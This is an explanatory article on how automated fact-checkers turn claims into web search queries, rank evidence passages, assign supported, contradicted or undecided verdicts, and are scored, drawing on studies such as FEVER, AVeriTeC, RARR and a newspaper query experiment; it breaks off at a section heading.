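# Checking claims by web search: queries, evidence ranking and three-way verdicts

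## What does it mean to check a claim against the web?

Automated fact-checking uses software to compare a statement with published evidence and report whether the evidence supports it. Journalists did this work by hand long before computer scientists took it up. Newspapers and publishers check their own copy before publication, and organisations such as PolitiFact check what public figures have already said. In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) estimate that checking a single claim by hand takes several hours or days, far too long to keep up with what people post online.

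A *claim*, in this field, is a statement that someone can check against evidence. Plenty of sentences fail that test. "I woke up at 7 am today" is about the world, but nobody else could collect the evidence for it, and "cubist art is beautiful" is a matter of taste; both examples come from Guo and colleagues. A *checker* is the whole automated system that takes a claim and outputs a *verdict* on it. Checkers that use the web work in four stages:

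1. Query writing. The checker turns the claim into one or more *queries*, the words it sends to a search engine.
2. Search. The engine returns a list of pages, each with a *snippet*, the short extract that appears under a search result. Some checkers work from the snippets alone, while others fetch the pages.
3. Passage ranking. The checker cuts the fetched pages into *passages* of a few sentences each, scores every passage for relevance and keeps the best. Those passages are its *evidence*.
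4. Verdict. A model compares the claim with the evidence and outputs one of three answers: supported, contradicted or undecided.

Guo and colleagues divide the process a little differently. They start with a stage in which a person or a system picks out the claims worth checking, and they add a written justification to the verdict. They also treat the first three stages above as one, "evidence retrieval". Keeping those three stages separate makes it easier to see where an error began.

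### One claim, from query to verdict

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built RARR, a system that checks and corrects text written by language models, the programs behind chatbots. The system itself uses a language model, Google's PaLM, instructed with worked examples. In one example, the text to be checked is about the nasal cycle, the slow alternation of airflow between the nostrils, and includes the sentence "When you sleep, you switch about every 45 minutes."

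The example begins with four queries: whether the nose switches between nostrils, how often it does so, why, and what the nasal cycle is. Take the second, "How often do your nostrils switch?" The system sends each query to Google Search and fetches five pages. It then slides a window four sentences long down every page, which yields a large set of overlapping passages, and a relevance model scores each passage against the query. Only the top passage for each query survives. (Gao and colleagues call these passages "evidence snippets", a common usage that invites confusion with the extracts on a results page.)

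For the nostril question, the passage in the example gives an average of about two hours between switches and credits the figure to a small 2016 study in the journal PLOS One. The language model writes down the answer that the original text implies, 45 minutes, and the answer that the passage implies, two hours. Because these differ, it outputs "disagrees". RARR has only two outcomes, agreement and disagreement. In the three-way scheme, this claim is contradicted. Unlike most checkers, RARR then rewrites the sentence to say that the sleeper's nostrils switch about every two hours.

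### Support and truth

The 2016 study is available, and its findings complicate the claim. Kahana-Zweig, Geva-Sagiv and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring and Characterizing the Human Nasal Cycle*, recorded the airflow in each nostril of 33 healthy people for about 24 hours. The dominant nostril switched every 2.02 hours on average while people were awake and every 4.5 hours while they were asleep.

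The original sentence was about sleep, so "contradicted" is the right verdict, and the sentence is further from the truth than the passage suggests. But the corrected sentence is also wrong, by more than a factor of two, and a checker given it with the same passage would naturally return "supported". No stage malfunctioned, but the word "sleep" was missing from both the query and the passage, and later stages had no way to recover it.

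A verdict describes a relation between a claim *c* and a set of passages *E*. It can be written as *v* = *f*(*c*, *E*), where *f* is the procedure the checker follows. The state of the world affects the verdict only through *E*, so if the passages are mistaken, out of date or about something slightly different, a faultless *f* will still produce a misleading *v*. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", since many systems use Wikipedia or highly ranked search results without assessing whether they are reliable. Gao and colleagues generally avoid even the term "fact-checking" for their own system, because tracing a claim to a source does not make the source correct.

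### Where the three verdicts come from

Early systems often sorted claims into true and false. A third verdict, for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes, became standard with a dataset called FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification). Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators turn sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages into short claims, each about a single fact. The annotators then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, swapping one person or place for another, or making them more general or more specific. This produced 185,445 claims, some supported by Wikipedia and some not.

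Annotators who had not seen the source sentence labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also had to record the sentences that justified their choice. These sentences, called *gold evidence*, let researchers test whether a checker found the right material as well as the right answer. Annotators were instructed to consider only the selected sentences and decide whether these gave them strong reason to believe the claim, or stronger reason to disbelieve it. They used "not enough info" for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle.

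That definition makes sense for a closed collection, which annotators can in principle search completely, but nobody can search the whole web. An undecided verdict from a web checker may mean that no one has published the answer, or that the query missed the page containing it. The verdict describes only the evidence found, so a better query can change it even when the facts stay the same.

People can disagree about what counts as undecided even when they have the same evidence. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but people can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues therefore told annotators to choose "not enough info" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" unless they found something more explicit, such as a report that Canada had refused her citizenship. Five years later, the guidelines for another dataset gave the opposite advice on the same claim. They allowed annotators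 to choose "refuted", on the grounds that so much information about Shakira is available that a Canadian connection would have left some trace.

The later dataset, AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), holds 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators first rewrote claims that made no sense out of context. For example, "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" became a claim about Nigeria because a Nigerian presidential candidate had said it. They then broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answered them from web pages, using pages older than the claim where possible. A different annotator, who saw only the questions and answers, gave a second verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and claims on which they still disagreed were discarded.

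Under the guidelines, finding no record counts as evidence against a claim only where one would expect a record to exist, as in the Shakira example. One might not expect a record that contradicts the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence, because documents about an earlier curfew could easily never have reached the internet, so that claim stays undecided. Professional fact-checkers often mark a claim false when they can find nothing to support it, but AVeriTeC's annotators were instructed not to do this.

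Schlichtkrull and colleagues also added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". It covers claims on which good sources disagree, and claims that are accurate but mislead by omission, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. Checkers with three verdicts usually put both kinds under undecided, together with claims for which there is hardly any evidence.

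### Scoring a checker

Researchers test a checker by running it on claims whose correct ("gold") verdicts are known and counting how many it gets right. The invented results below cover 20 claims. Most are contradicted, as in AVeriTeC, where 62% of the test claims are labelled "refuted". For simplicity, each supported or contradicted claim has exactly one gold passage.

| Gold verdict | Claims | Checker: supported | Checker: contradicted | Checker: undecided | Gold passage in top 5 | F1 |
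|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.727 |
| Contradicted | 12 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 10 | 0.846 |
| Undecided | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | none exists | 0.000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the gold verdict: 4 + 11 + 0 out of 20, or 75%.

*Recall at k* measures the ranking stage. It is the share of gold passages that appear among the first *k* passages in the checker's ranking. Here, 14 of the 17 gold passages appear in the first 5, so recall at 5 is 0.82. A larger *k* never lowers recall, but it also adds more irrelevant text to the verdict stage's input. On the open web, the same fact may appear on dozens of pages, and a checker can score lower because it found a good page that no annotator marked.

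*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for a single verdict, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The checker output "contradicted" 14 times and was right 11 times, a precision of 0.79. It found 11 of the 12 claims that really were contradicted, a recall of 0.92. Its F1 for "contradicted" is therefore 0.846. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores over all verdicts, in this case 0.52. It is far below the accuracy because the checker identified none of the three undecided claims, and that verdict counts for a third of the average despite having so few claims.

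In *Fathom*, Bin Rashid and Hakak (2025) report that a small checker reached 72% accuracy on AVeriTeC's development claims but a macro-F1 of 0.42, with a score of zero on conflicting evidence. A program that always answered "refuted", without searching, would have reached 61% accuracy on the same claims.

A checker can also reach the right verdict from the wrong evidence. Thorne and colleagues therefore gave credit for "supported" and "refuted" verdicts only if the checker also returned correct evidence. This rule lowered the accuracy of their own first system from 50.91% to 31.87%, so more than a third of its correct labels had rested on wrong or incomplete evidence.

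### Who uses checkers

Researchers mention newsrooms more than any other users, but the tools they build are not a very good match for what newsrooms want. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, reviewed 100 highly cited papers. In 22% the aim was to automate fact-checking entirely, and in 18% it was to help journalists write fact-checks. More than half were vague about how anyone would use the result. A good professional fact-check consists mainly of finding and explaining evidence, and the label is almost an afterthought, so a journalist may get more from the search and ranking stages than from the verdict.

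In a survey of 141 organisations for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 53.3% had built AI tools into their work. The most common use was research and information gathering, at 77.4%. Over the next three years, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role and only 5.8% expected it to lead. The survey covers AI tools of every kind, so it doesn't show how many newsrooms run a complete checker.

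Readers mostly encounter checkers inside chatbots. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of people across its markets use a chatbot for news every week, and that a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is. On the social network X, people reply to a post and ask the built-in assistant, Grok, whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault and colleagues) found that such requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Language models also write some of X's Community Notes, the short corrections that users rate before they appear under a post. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes a three-month field test in which raters with differing political views scored these notes higher than notes written by people.

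The claims readers bring differ from those in the datasets. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a definite verdict on a post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Some of those verdicts are surely mistaken, but the mix of true and false claims is very different from AVeriTeC's, and accuracy measured on one mix may not carry over to the other. Wack and Warren also found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked a source. Most of the rest mentioned only unnamed "reports" or searches, so readers could not see what evidence the verdict was based on.

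Researchers use checkers to measure how often a language model produces falsehoods. They break its answers into individual claims, check each one and report the share that the evidence supports. *SAGE* (2025) describes two well-known tools for this: FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, and SAFE, which sends Google a query for each claim. SAGE's own method is for short answers. It searches repeatedly and refines the query each time, so each answer takes more resources to check. When an evaluation has thousands of claims, people can read only a small sample of the verdicts, and any mistakes the checker makes on the rest go uncorrected into the language model's score.

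## Why not search for the claim word for word?

The simplest query is the claim itself. It takes no effort to write and leaves nothing out, and some early checkers relied on it. *Automated Query Generation for Evidence Collection from Web Search Engines* (Prieto-Chavana, Weeds and Weir, 2023) describes a 2016 system by Popat and colleagues that sent whole claims to Google and collected the first three pages of results. But a search engine looks for pages that resemble the query, and the page that settles a claim may not resemble it much. An *over-specific query* misses useful pages because it includes too much of the claim's detail or wording. If the query is over-general, it has lost the word that would separate the useful page from thousands of others on the same subject.

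People rarely type whole sentences into a search engine. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) cites an analysis of about 15 million queries from a month of MSN searches, in which the average query had 2.4 words and 99.9% had fewer than 12. Short queries have typically returned better results than long ones in the same search system. Some words in a long query matter more than others, and the engine has to work out which.

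### How detail spoils a search

Searching for a claim word for word sometimes returns nothing. SAFE is a tool that uses a language model to write a Google query for each claim in a chatbot's answer. When Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, reused SAFE's instructions for writing queries, they found that most of the queries contained quotation marks, which restrict a search to pages with exactly those words in that order. Many searches returned nothing, so they removed the quotation marks.

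In other cases the search engine returns plenty of pages, but they only repeat the claim. A sentence copied from a social media post best matches that post, followed by its copies and the news stories that quote it. Ten such pages may hold no more information than one. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) describes a system that writes queries about different aspects of a claim, partly to avoid evidence that resembles the claim only in wording.

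A claim's details can also be false, which biases the search. The sentence about the nasal cycle said that the nostrils switch every 45 minutes. A query that includes "45 minutes" favours pages containing that number over a page that says two hours. RARR's query, "How often do your nostrils switch?", left the number out. True details, by contrast, help the engine find the page that confirms them. Word-for-word search therefore favours a "supported" verdict, unless someone has already debunked the claim in the same words.

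Finally, the deciding fact may appear only on pages worded differently from the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the constructed example "The founder of Acme was born in France." Checking it takes three passages, which say that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The claim doesn't mention Mira or Alder, and the third passage shares only the name "France" with it.

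The harm done by extra words depends on how the search engine treats them. If the claim is in quotation marks, a single wrong word can mean the search returns nothing. The keyword search that Pavlíček and colleagues use joins the claim's words with "or", so a passage needs to contain only one of them, and an extra word can change the ranking but cannot exclude a passage. Detail can even help. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) reports that evidence was easier to find for the detailed claims in the body of Wikipedia articles than for the broader ones in their opening sections, probably because the detailed claims share more words with the text that supports them. Detail helps in this way only when the claim and its evidence are worded similarly, as they often are when one was written from the other.

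### Dropping words until something comes back

Karadzhov, Nakov and colleagues (2017), in *Fully Automated Fact Checking Using External Sources*, built a checker that shortens the claim before searching, and shortens it further if the search fails. Their claims came from the fact-checking site Snopes and ran to two sentences on average. The method has five steps:

1. Keep only the claim's nouns, verbs and adjectives.
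2. Rank these words by *tf-idf*, a score for how distinctive a word is.
3. Add all the claim's *named entities*: the names of people, places and organisations.
4. Send a query of 5 to 10 tokens (roughly, words) to the search engine.
5. If nothing comes back, drop the last token and search again, repeating until there are results.

The usual formula for a word *w* in a claim *c* is tf-idf(*w*, *c*) = tf(*w*, *c*) × log(*N* / df(*w*)), where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the claim, *N* is the number of documents in a large reference collection, and df is how many of them contain the word. Karadzhov and colleagues took their counts from Wikipedia and a large archive of news text. Most words occur only once in a short claim, so the ranking depends almost entirely on rarity. In a collection of a million documents, using natural logarithms, a word found in 1,000 of them scores 6.9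 and a word found in 100,000 scores 2.3.

One of their examples is the claim that the Texas teenager Ahmed Mohamed "was arrested and accused of creating a 'hoax bomb'" after he took a home-assembled clock to school. The system turned it into this query: Texas, Ahmed Mohamed, hoax, bomb, clock, arrested, accused. The first step removed small words such as "was" and "of". The final query also left out the nouns "teenager" and "school". The search found a Business Insider article about the arrest, and the claim was true.

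That query did not need the fifth step, which Karadzhov and colleagues call relaxation. If it had returned nothing, the system would have dropped "accused", then "arrested", then "clock". After five drops, only "Texas" and "Ahmed Mohamed" would remain, and because the state is large and the name is common, the search could return many unrelated pages. Names come first in the query, so the system drops them last. If the claim had wrongly placed the boy in Ohio, the system would have kept "Ohio" longer than any other word.

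Relaxation also happens only when a search returns nothing, so it doesn't help when the results are poor. In a second example from the same paper, the claim asks whether the restaurant chain Chipotle is "closing all their locations soon", and the query consisted of the words Chipotle, dining, locations, popular and closed. The first step had removed "all" and "soon" because they aren't nouns, verbs or adjectives, although they make the claim alarming. The best match was a Chicago Tribune story about Chipotle's plan to open a burger restaurant, which makes a mass closure less likely but doesn't rule it out. Because the search had returned pages, the system didn't try other words.

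The complete checker was right on 80.0% of its test claims, against 66.7% for a program that always answers "false". The experiments compared classifiers, search engines and kinds of web text, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the queries.

### 390 claims from a newspaper

Prieto-Chavana and colleagues tested the search queries. They had watched sub-editors at a major British newspaper check facts, often starting with a web search. If no relevant page appeared, the sub-editor changed the query and tried again.

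To reproduce this, they took 100 articles that The Times and The Sunday Times published in May and June 2021. Annotators searched Bing for evidence on every sentence that contained something verifiable. They could use the rest of the article and retry as often as they liked, but the page they chose had to be on the first page of results. For each claim, they recorded the query that worked and the address of the chosen page, the *target*.

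Bing gave different results for the same query, so Prieto-Chavana and colleagues ran every human query 12 times over three days and kept only the 390 claims whose target appeared in at least half of the runs. They then used several methods to write a query for each claim, ran each query three times and looked for the target among the first ten results.

| Query | Target found in at least two of three searches |
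|---|---|
| The whole claim, word for word | 17.2% |
| Noun phrases from the claim | 20.5% |
| Language model, shown one example | 20.5% |
| Language model, shown no examples | 26.2% |
| Language model, shown two examples | 26.4% |
| Language model, shown three examples | 31.5% |
| Named entities from the claim | 32.3% |
| Language model, fine-tuned on human queries | 41.8% |
| Best combination of methods | 49.7% |
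| Human query | 93.6% |

In the sentence "Netanyahu didn't become Israel's longest-serving prime minister by mistake", the fact to check is whether he was the longest-serving. The word-for-word query includes "by mistake", which is the journalist's comment. The named-entity query is just "Netanyahu, Israel". It omits "longest-serving", yet queries of this type found the target almost twice as often as whole claims did.

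The methods also succeeded on different claims. The fine-tuned model found 163 targets and the named-entity queries found 126, but they had only 96 in common, which is why merging the results of several queries did better than any single method.

A claim entered the dataset only if its human query kept finding the target, so the 93.6% score was bound to start high and doesn't measure human skill. The shortfall from 100% reflects changes in Bing's results. About two months after the dataset was built, almost 5% of the targets no longer appeared for their own human queries in any of the three searches. The filter also removed claims with unstable results, which probably made the remaining searches easier than ordinary ones.

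Only one page per claim counted as right, so a query that found equally good evidence on another page scored as a failure. Prieto-Chavana and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound. This rule may have especially lowered the scores of word-for-word queries. Other news outlets had often repeated the newspaper's claims, and searching for whole sentences from a news article is likely to bring up those reports. The annotators, however, had instructions to choose first-hand sources over news reports where they could. Some of the gap between 17.2% and the other scores may therefore reflect the choice of target pages, though it is hard to say how much.

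### Too little detail

The fine-tuned model mostly failed in the opposite way. In a sample of its failures, the most common fault, at 30%, was leaving out a key term. For example, one claim says that Hostelling Scotland, a youth hostel organisation, turned 90 that year. The human query was "hosteling scotland history" and the model's was "hostelling scotland". The word "history" isn't in the claim; the annotator added it after thinking about what kind of page would give a founding date.

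In another 26.7% of the sample, the query needed context from outside the sentence. For example, one claim described an opening ceremony at the National Stadium in Tokyo without mentioning the Olympics, and the model searched for the stadium. In 16.7%, the model picked the wrong name. It searched for "Priti Patel" when given a claim that she was considering withdrawing Britain from part of the European Social Charter, which gave some visa applicants a discount. A further 16.7% of the queries were unrelated to the claim and seemed to come from the training examples. Only 6.7% copied the claim's text, and the remaining 3.3% had no apparent fault.

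These shares are consistent with a sample of just 30 queries, so the exact order of the causes means little. The model was also limited to 16 tokens per query and trained on short queries written by people, which would skew its errors towards too little detail.

Some of the human queries name the subject and the property in question but leave out the claimed value. For a claim about the height at which the Galileo satellites operate, the annotator searched for "galileo operating height" and omitted the 23,000 km. For one about changes to the OECD's growth forecast, the query named the organisation, the forecast and the month, but none of the percentages. For a claim about prizes in California's vaccine lottery, the query ended in "amount" rather than a figure. The annotators didn't always omit the value. The query for a claim about Uber's tax bill included "£2billion". As a rule of thumb,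 though, omitting the value avoids both faults, because the query keeps the key term and drops the detail most likely to be false.

### Searching in a false headline's own words

The largest body of evidence on copied wording comes from studies of people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) describes five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles, with or without searching online first. In all five, searching made people more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. In the first, encouraging people to search raised that probability by 5.7 percentage points.

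For the fifth, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google queries and the top ten results. About 9% of the queries about false or misleading articles were the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one site that NewsGuard, a service that rates news outlets, scored as unreliable, compared with 21% of all other queries. Part of the difference arises because searching for a headline naturally returns the article itself. With the original article excluded, the figures were 57% and 18%.

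One of the articles warned of an "engineered famine" caused by Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the queries people wrote to check it, 63% of those that included "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets are unlikely to use the phrase, so searching for it leads to what researchers call a *data void*, a topic or term for which a search engine has little credible material. Some publishers create data voids deliberately by repeating a distinctive phrase across their stories and encouraging readers to search for it.

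The participants chose their own queries, so comparing the 77% and 21% doesn't isolate the effect of wording. People with lower digital literacy pasted headlines more often, and people may have done so more often for some articles than for others. The famine example is better evidence about wording because the article stays the same and one word changes, but it is only one article.

The experiment's findings about search results apply to checkers too, since a checker that sends Google a distinctive false phrase will get much the same pages as a person would. It can discard the article under investigation, but judging by the 57% figure, this probably isn't enough, because other unreliable sites carry the same story. A checker could also block sites with poor ratings. The experiment counted a query as bad if even one of its ten results was unreliable, and whether that result affects a verdict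 depends on how the checker ranks its evidence.

The effect on belief does not carry over, because it concerns how people weigh what they read. It also varies among people. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 participants found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet. The fifth experiment also used popular articles less than 72 hours old, when few fact-checks exist, whereas many of the claims that researchers give to checkers are years old. The experiment is more relevant to claims that have just begun to spread.

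### Queries written by current models

The newspaper study used T5, a now outdated language model with 800 million parameters. The more recent tests below use far more capable models, but none repeats the newspaper experiment.

In *JointCQ*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison with word-for-word search. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to split chatbot answers into claims and write a Google query for each one. Each query in the training examples had to relate directly to the claim, be concise and focused on one idea, and use natural language that suits a search engine. When they sent Google the claims instead of the queries and changed nothing else, the F1 score for detecting false sentences fell by 4.82 points. The newspaper results might lead one to expect a much larger drop, but they count target pages, whereas this score is based on final verdicts.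 The claims also differ, because Xu and colleagues had already reduced the answers to short statements that make sense on their own, which removes much of the clutter found in a newspaper sentence.

Better instructions can also improve a model that already writes its own queries. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the published guidelines of the news agency AFP's fact-checkers into instructions for an existing checker, DEFAME. When DEFAME searched a stored collection of documents and used the instructions only to gather evidence, its accuracy on AVeriTeC claims rose by 3.0 points, or about 15 of 491 claims, with both GPT-4o and its smaller version. Accuracy also rose on the open web, from 54.5% to 60.1% with GPT-4o, when DEFAME used the instructions for both gathering evidence and reaching a verdict.

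Chen and colleagues print the queries used to check a claim that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States. The original checker combined Trump's name with "vaccines voluntary mandatory September 2020" and concluded that the evidence conflicted. The instructed version also tried adding "statement" and "executive order", the kinds of document that would settle the matter. It found an official document saying that public health is mainly the responsibility of state and local governments, and correctly chose "refuted".

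Demanding an exact match can lead to a wrong verdict even when the query leaves out the claim's figure. This happened with the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. None of the printed queries, from either version of the checker, contains the figure 52%. The original version found estimates of 53 to 54% and correctly accepted the claim. The instructed version searched more precisely, for particular statistical agencies and official reports, but found no direct confirmation of the figure for 2020 and returned "not enough information". Chen and colleagues attribute the error to an overly strict standard of proof.

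Other results suggest that the wording of the query matters less in some settings. Pavlíček and colleagues tested 293 claims from FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. They compared using the claim as the only query with procedures in which a model wrote questions or follow-up queries. With small collections of evidence, the claim alone retrieved all the evidence needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence to find. With the full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy using the claim alone was 17 to 29 points lower, and none of the other procedures recovered the lost accuracy.

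This is good evidence that model-written queries don't always help, but it doesn't show that searching for a claim word for word works well on the web. The search combined loose keyword matching with a comparison of meaning and returned up to 40 candidate passages, so an extra word in the query could not eliminate every result the way it can on a live search engine. The queries also came from a single 9-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model might have written better queries.

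Chatbots rarely search for a user's message word for word. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the messages had more than 20 words, while almost all the search queries had fewer than 10 to 15. People typically search with two to four words. When a chatbot searched repeatedly for the same message, its queries became more specific, with added dates, places and names. Amani and colleagues expect this to improve the results, but measured only the specificity. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed searches by AI agents, lists "overly narrow search direction" as one typical reason for missing key evidence.

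Most of the words in a chatbot's first query came from the conversation with the user. If a user pastes in a false headline, the chatbot may therefore search for its distinctive phrases, even after shortening the rest of the sentence.

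## How do paraphrased queries widen the search?

A checker that sends one query depends on a single guess about the wording of the useful page. Sending several makes it less dependent on any one guess. In the newspaper query study, merged results found more target pages than any single method did. Checkers get their extra queries in six main ways. The table applies each to a claim that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, broke election rules by speaking at a rally in Howrah on 6 April. The claim is real, but the queries are illustrative.

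| Method | Possible queries |
|---|---|
| Reword the claim | Modi Howrah rally election rules violation |
| Ask about its parts | When did Howrah vote? How long before voting must campaigning stop in India? |
| Split it into smaller claims | Modi spoke at a rally in Howrah on 6 April. The rally broke election rules. |
| Restore missing names and dates | Modi rally, Howrah, West Bengal assembly election, 6 April 2021 |
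| Translate it | The same questions in Bengali or Hindi |
| Write a hypothetical answer | Campaigning must stop 48 hours before voting. Howrah voted on 10 April, so the rally broke no rule. |

The claim is false because Howrah voted on 10 April and the ban on campaigning covers only the last 48 hours. The claim includes neither the polling date nor the ban, so paraphrasing it would probably return more reports of the rally, whereas a question can target the missing facts.

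Many checkers combine these methods. *SUCEA* (2025) describes one that splits a claim, then has a language model add names and replace pronouns so that each part makes sense alone. The system in *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) adds a date and a short description of each person or thing the claim mentions. It then writes one precise query and one broad query, using search operators such as quotation marks and site restrictions.

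### Questions instead of statements

For *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) paid people to read a claim and a professional fact-check of it, then reconstruct the investigation as two to five questions. Reviewers rejected questions that merely rephrased the claim. For the claim that the United States is the oldest democracy, the questions were when democracy was invented, when the United States became a country, and which democracies are the oldest. Claims needed about three questions on average. Other workers then searched for the answers, often rewording the questions to get better results.

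RARR, the system from the nostril example, writes its questions without a training set of this kind. Its prompt contains six worked examples, each pairing a text with the questions someone might google to verify it. The language model's output varies from run to run, so Gao and colleagues run it three times on each text and search for the union of the questions, meaning every question that appears in at least one run. A plain union removes only exact duplicates, so two wordings of the same question can both remain. When Gao and colleagues inspected 40 texts, the questions covered every aspect of the text in more than 80% of them.

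The RARR paper also tested two simpler kinds of query: the whole text, and each of its sentences. Because RARR edits the text it checks, the score combines *attribution* and *preservation*. Attribution is how well the evidence supports the edited text. For each sentence, an entailment model estimates the probability that each passage supports it, and attribution averages the highest probability for each sentence. Preservation is 1 minus the ratio of characters changed to the length of the original text. The table gives the harmonic mean of the two, out of 100, for three kinds of text written by language models.

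| Queries | Factual answers | Factual answers, no Wikipedia | Chains of reasoning | Chains of reasoning, no Wikipedia | Dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 68.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 43.1 |
| Each sentence | 67.8 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 56.7 | 32.6 |
| Whole text | 63.8 | not tested | 46.4 | not tested | 34.0 |

Sentence queries worked about as well as questions on factual answers and slightly better on chains of reasoning. Gao and colleagues point out that many of the factual answers read like Wikipedia, so their sentences often resembled existing pages. When they removed Wikipedia from the search results, scores on factual answers fell by 7.5 points with sentence queries and 3.8 with questions. Sentence queries worked badly on dialogue, probably because the replies were full of pronouns and references to earlier turns. The model that wrote the questions had access to those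 turns.

The scoring may also make sentence queries look better than they are. One text said that California produces the most peaches, and searching for that sentence found an article making the same claim. The more neutral query, "Which state produces the most peaches?", found a newer article naming South Carolina. RARR then had to edit the sentence, which lowered its preservation score. The preservation score penalises the edit whether or not the newer article is right.

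### Searching with a made-up answer

Even a good question may not look much like the page that answers it. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *HerO at AVeriTeC*, get round this by having a language model write a passage from an imaginary fact-check and searching for text that resembles it. Their system, HerO, came second in a 2024 competition on AVeriTeC claims. Its search has three steps:

1. A language model writes eight passages about the claim. The instructions allow it to support the claim, refute it, or find the evidence missing or mixed.
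2. A keyword search uses the claim and the eight passages to pick 10,000 sentences from a stored collection of web pages.
3. An embedding model, which turns text into a vector representing its meaning, converts the claim and each passage into vectors. The system averages the nine vectors and keeps the ten sentences whose vectors are closest to the average.

The query vector is *v* = (*g*(*c*) + *g*(*d*₁) + … + *g*(*d*₈)) / 9, where *g* is the embedding model, *c* the claim and *d*₁ to *d*₈ the passages. The passages may contain invented facts, but HerO never uses them as evidence. Averaging also limits how much an error in one passage can affect the search, since each passage has only a ninth of the weight, but it doesn't help if all eight contain the same mistake.

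The passages raised the retrieval score from 0.26 to 0.28. This score measures how closely the retrieved sentences match the wording of the annotators' answers. Adding the embedding step to a plain keyword search had raised it more, from 0.187 to 0.26. The method suits a stored collection better than the live web, because an ordinary search engine accepts words rather than an averaged vector, and a long passage makes a poor web query.

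### Merging the results

Several queries produce several lists of results, but the verdict stage can process only a limited amount of text. RARR selects up to five of the best passages for its questions to include in its final report. It scores a possible set by finding the highest relevance score in the set for each question and adding these scores up. A passage raises the total only if it is more relevant to some question than the others in the set, so sets that cover more questions tend to score higher.

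*Reciprocal rank fusion* merges whole lists, using only each page's position. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, give page *d* the score

score(*d*) = Σ 1 / (60 + *r*ᵢ(*d*)),

where *r*ᵢ(*d*) is the page's position in list *i*. In practice, a page gets nothing from a list that doesn't include it. A page ranked third in two lists scores 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317. It beats a page ranked first in a single list, which scores 1/61 = 0.0164. Without the 60, the order would reverse, with 2/3 against 1. The constant narrows the differences between positions, so that one eccentric list can't easily push a page to the top. Cormack and colleagues tried values from 0 to 500 and found 60 close to the best, although the choice made little difference.

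With short lists, the constant has a stronger effect than this example suggests. If each query returns ten results, a page ranked tenth in two lists scores 0.0286 and still beats a page ranked first in one. With up to seven lists of this length, the formula ranks pages by how many lists they appear in, and position matters only among pages that appear in the same number of lists.

This makes sense when all the lists answer the same question, as they did in the original experiments. Cormack and colleagues merged the results that different search systems returned for the same queries, and the method beat the best single system and two rival methods by 4 to 5% on average. It makes less sense when each query concerns a different part of a claim. A general report on the West Bengal election might appear in the lists for Modi's rally, the polling date and the campaign rules, while the page that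 states the 48-hour rule appears in only one. The general report would then outrank that page just because it appears in more lists. Near-duplicate queries make this worse, because a page they all return scores once for each query.

*Towards Improving Retrieval for the Verification of Natural Numerical Claims* (Prabhu, 2024) compared six other ways of merging. The best scaled each query's relevance scores from 0 to 1 and gave every result its highest score from any query, reaching a recall at 100 of 0.82. Adding the scores instead gave a similar recall, 0.80, but a worse order among the top ten. Keeping only the first result for each query cut recall to 0.37. According to Prabhu, adding favours results that match every query, while taking the highest score lets a result rank highly by matching the query for one part of the claim. However, the test somewhat favoured the best method, because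 it counted a result as relevant if it closely matched any one of the same queries.

### What splitting gains and costs

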